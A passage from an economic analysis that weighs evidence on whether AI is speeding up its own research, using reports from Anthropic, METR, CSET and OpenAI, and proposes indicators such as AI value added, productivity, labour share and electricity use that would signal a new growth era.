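Direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues, because public tests of AI models don't measure how much they speed up research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This agrees with the calculation above, but it doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up, such as 50 per cent.

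Outsiders also can't check such a finding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews an earlier risk assessment by Anthropic, objects that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate and that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

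Some of the most striking figures from these companies measure research inputs rather than output. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, doubling every 27 days. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI presumably thinks the money is well spent, but spending could rise this fast whether the agents double a researcher's output or increase it by a tenth.

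Even a real acceleration might stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can learn that kind of work by trial and error, but most work outside software and mathematics doesn't give such quick feedback. A narrow acceleration would appear in the information series but perhaps not in the others.

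### What readings would show a new mode?

Growth in computing would not be enough to mark a new era of economic growth. The total capacity of AI chips doubles every seven to nine months, but computing has grown quickly for eighty years without speeding up the rest of the economy.

Computers' share of American business income has fallen since 2000, but spending on AI is now growing much faster than the economy, so its share of total output is rising. However, much of that money still comes from investors, who can stop supplying it.

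Stronger evidence would look like this:

- AI's value added passes 1 per cent of world output and still at least doubles every year, with customers rather than investors paying for most of it. From 0.1 per cent, a sector that triples yearly gets there in a little over two years.
- American productivity grows by more than 4 per cent a year for at least five years, including in industries that neither make nor sell AI. The surge of the 1990s lasted longer than that but was much weaker.
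- Labour's share falls by several points within a few years while productivity accelerates. A fall on its own could just mean that employers were keeping more of the same output.
- World electricity use grows by 10 per cent a year or more, if machines are building more machines. On the software path it might not.
- AI progress keeps accelerating after companies stop adding researchers and chips. The shortages that the IEA describes could provide a partial test, because if chip supplies tighten and progress slows in proportion, AI is not yet driving its own improvement.
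- World output grows by more than 5 per cent a year for several years without a slump to recover from. Its fastest sustained growth so far, from 1950 to 1970, was 4.9 per cent in De Long's series without new goods.

Someone else might reasonably set these thresholds a point or two higher or lower, but no reading available in late 2026 comes close to meeting them. The first is the most useful to track, because AI companies' revenue is growing fast enough for the sector to reach it before the end of the decade, and listed companies' quarterly accounts will show fairly promptly whether it keeps growing.
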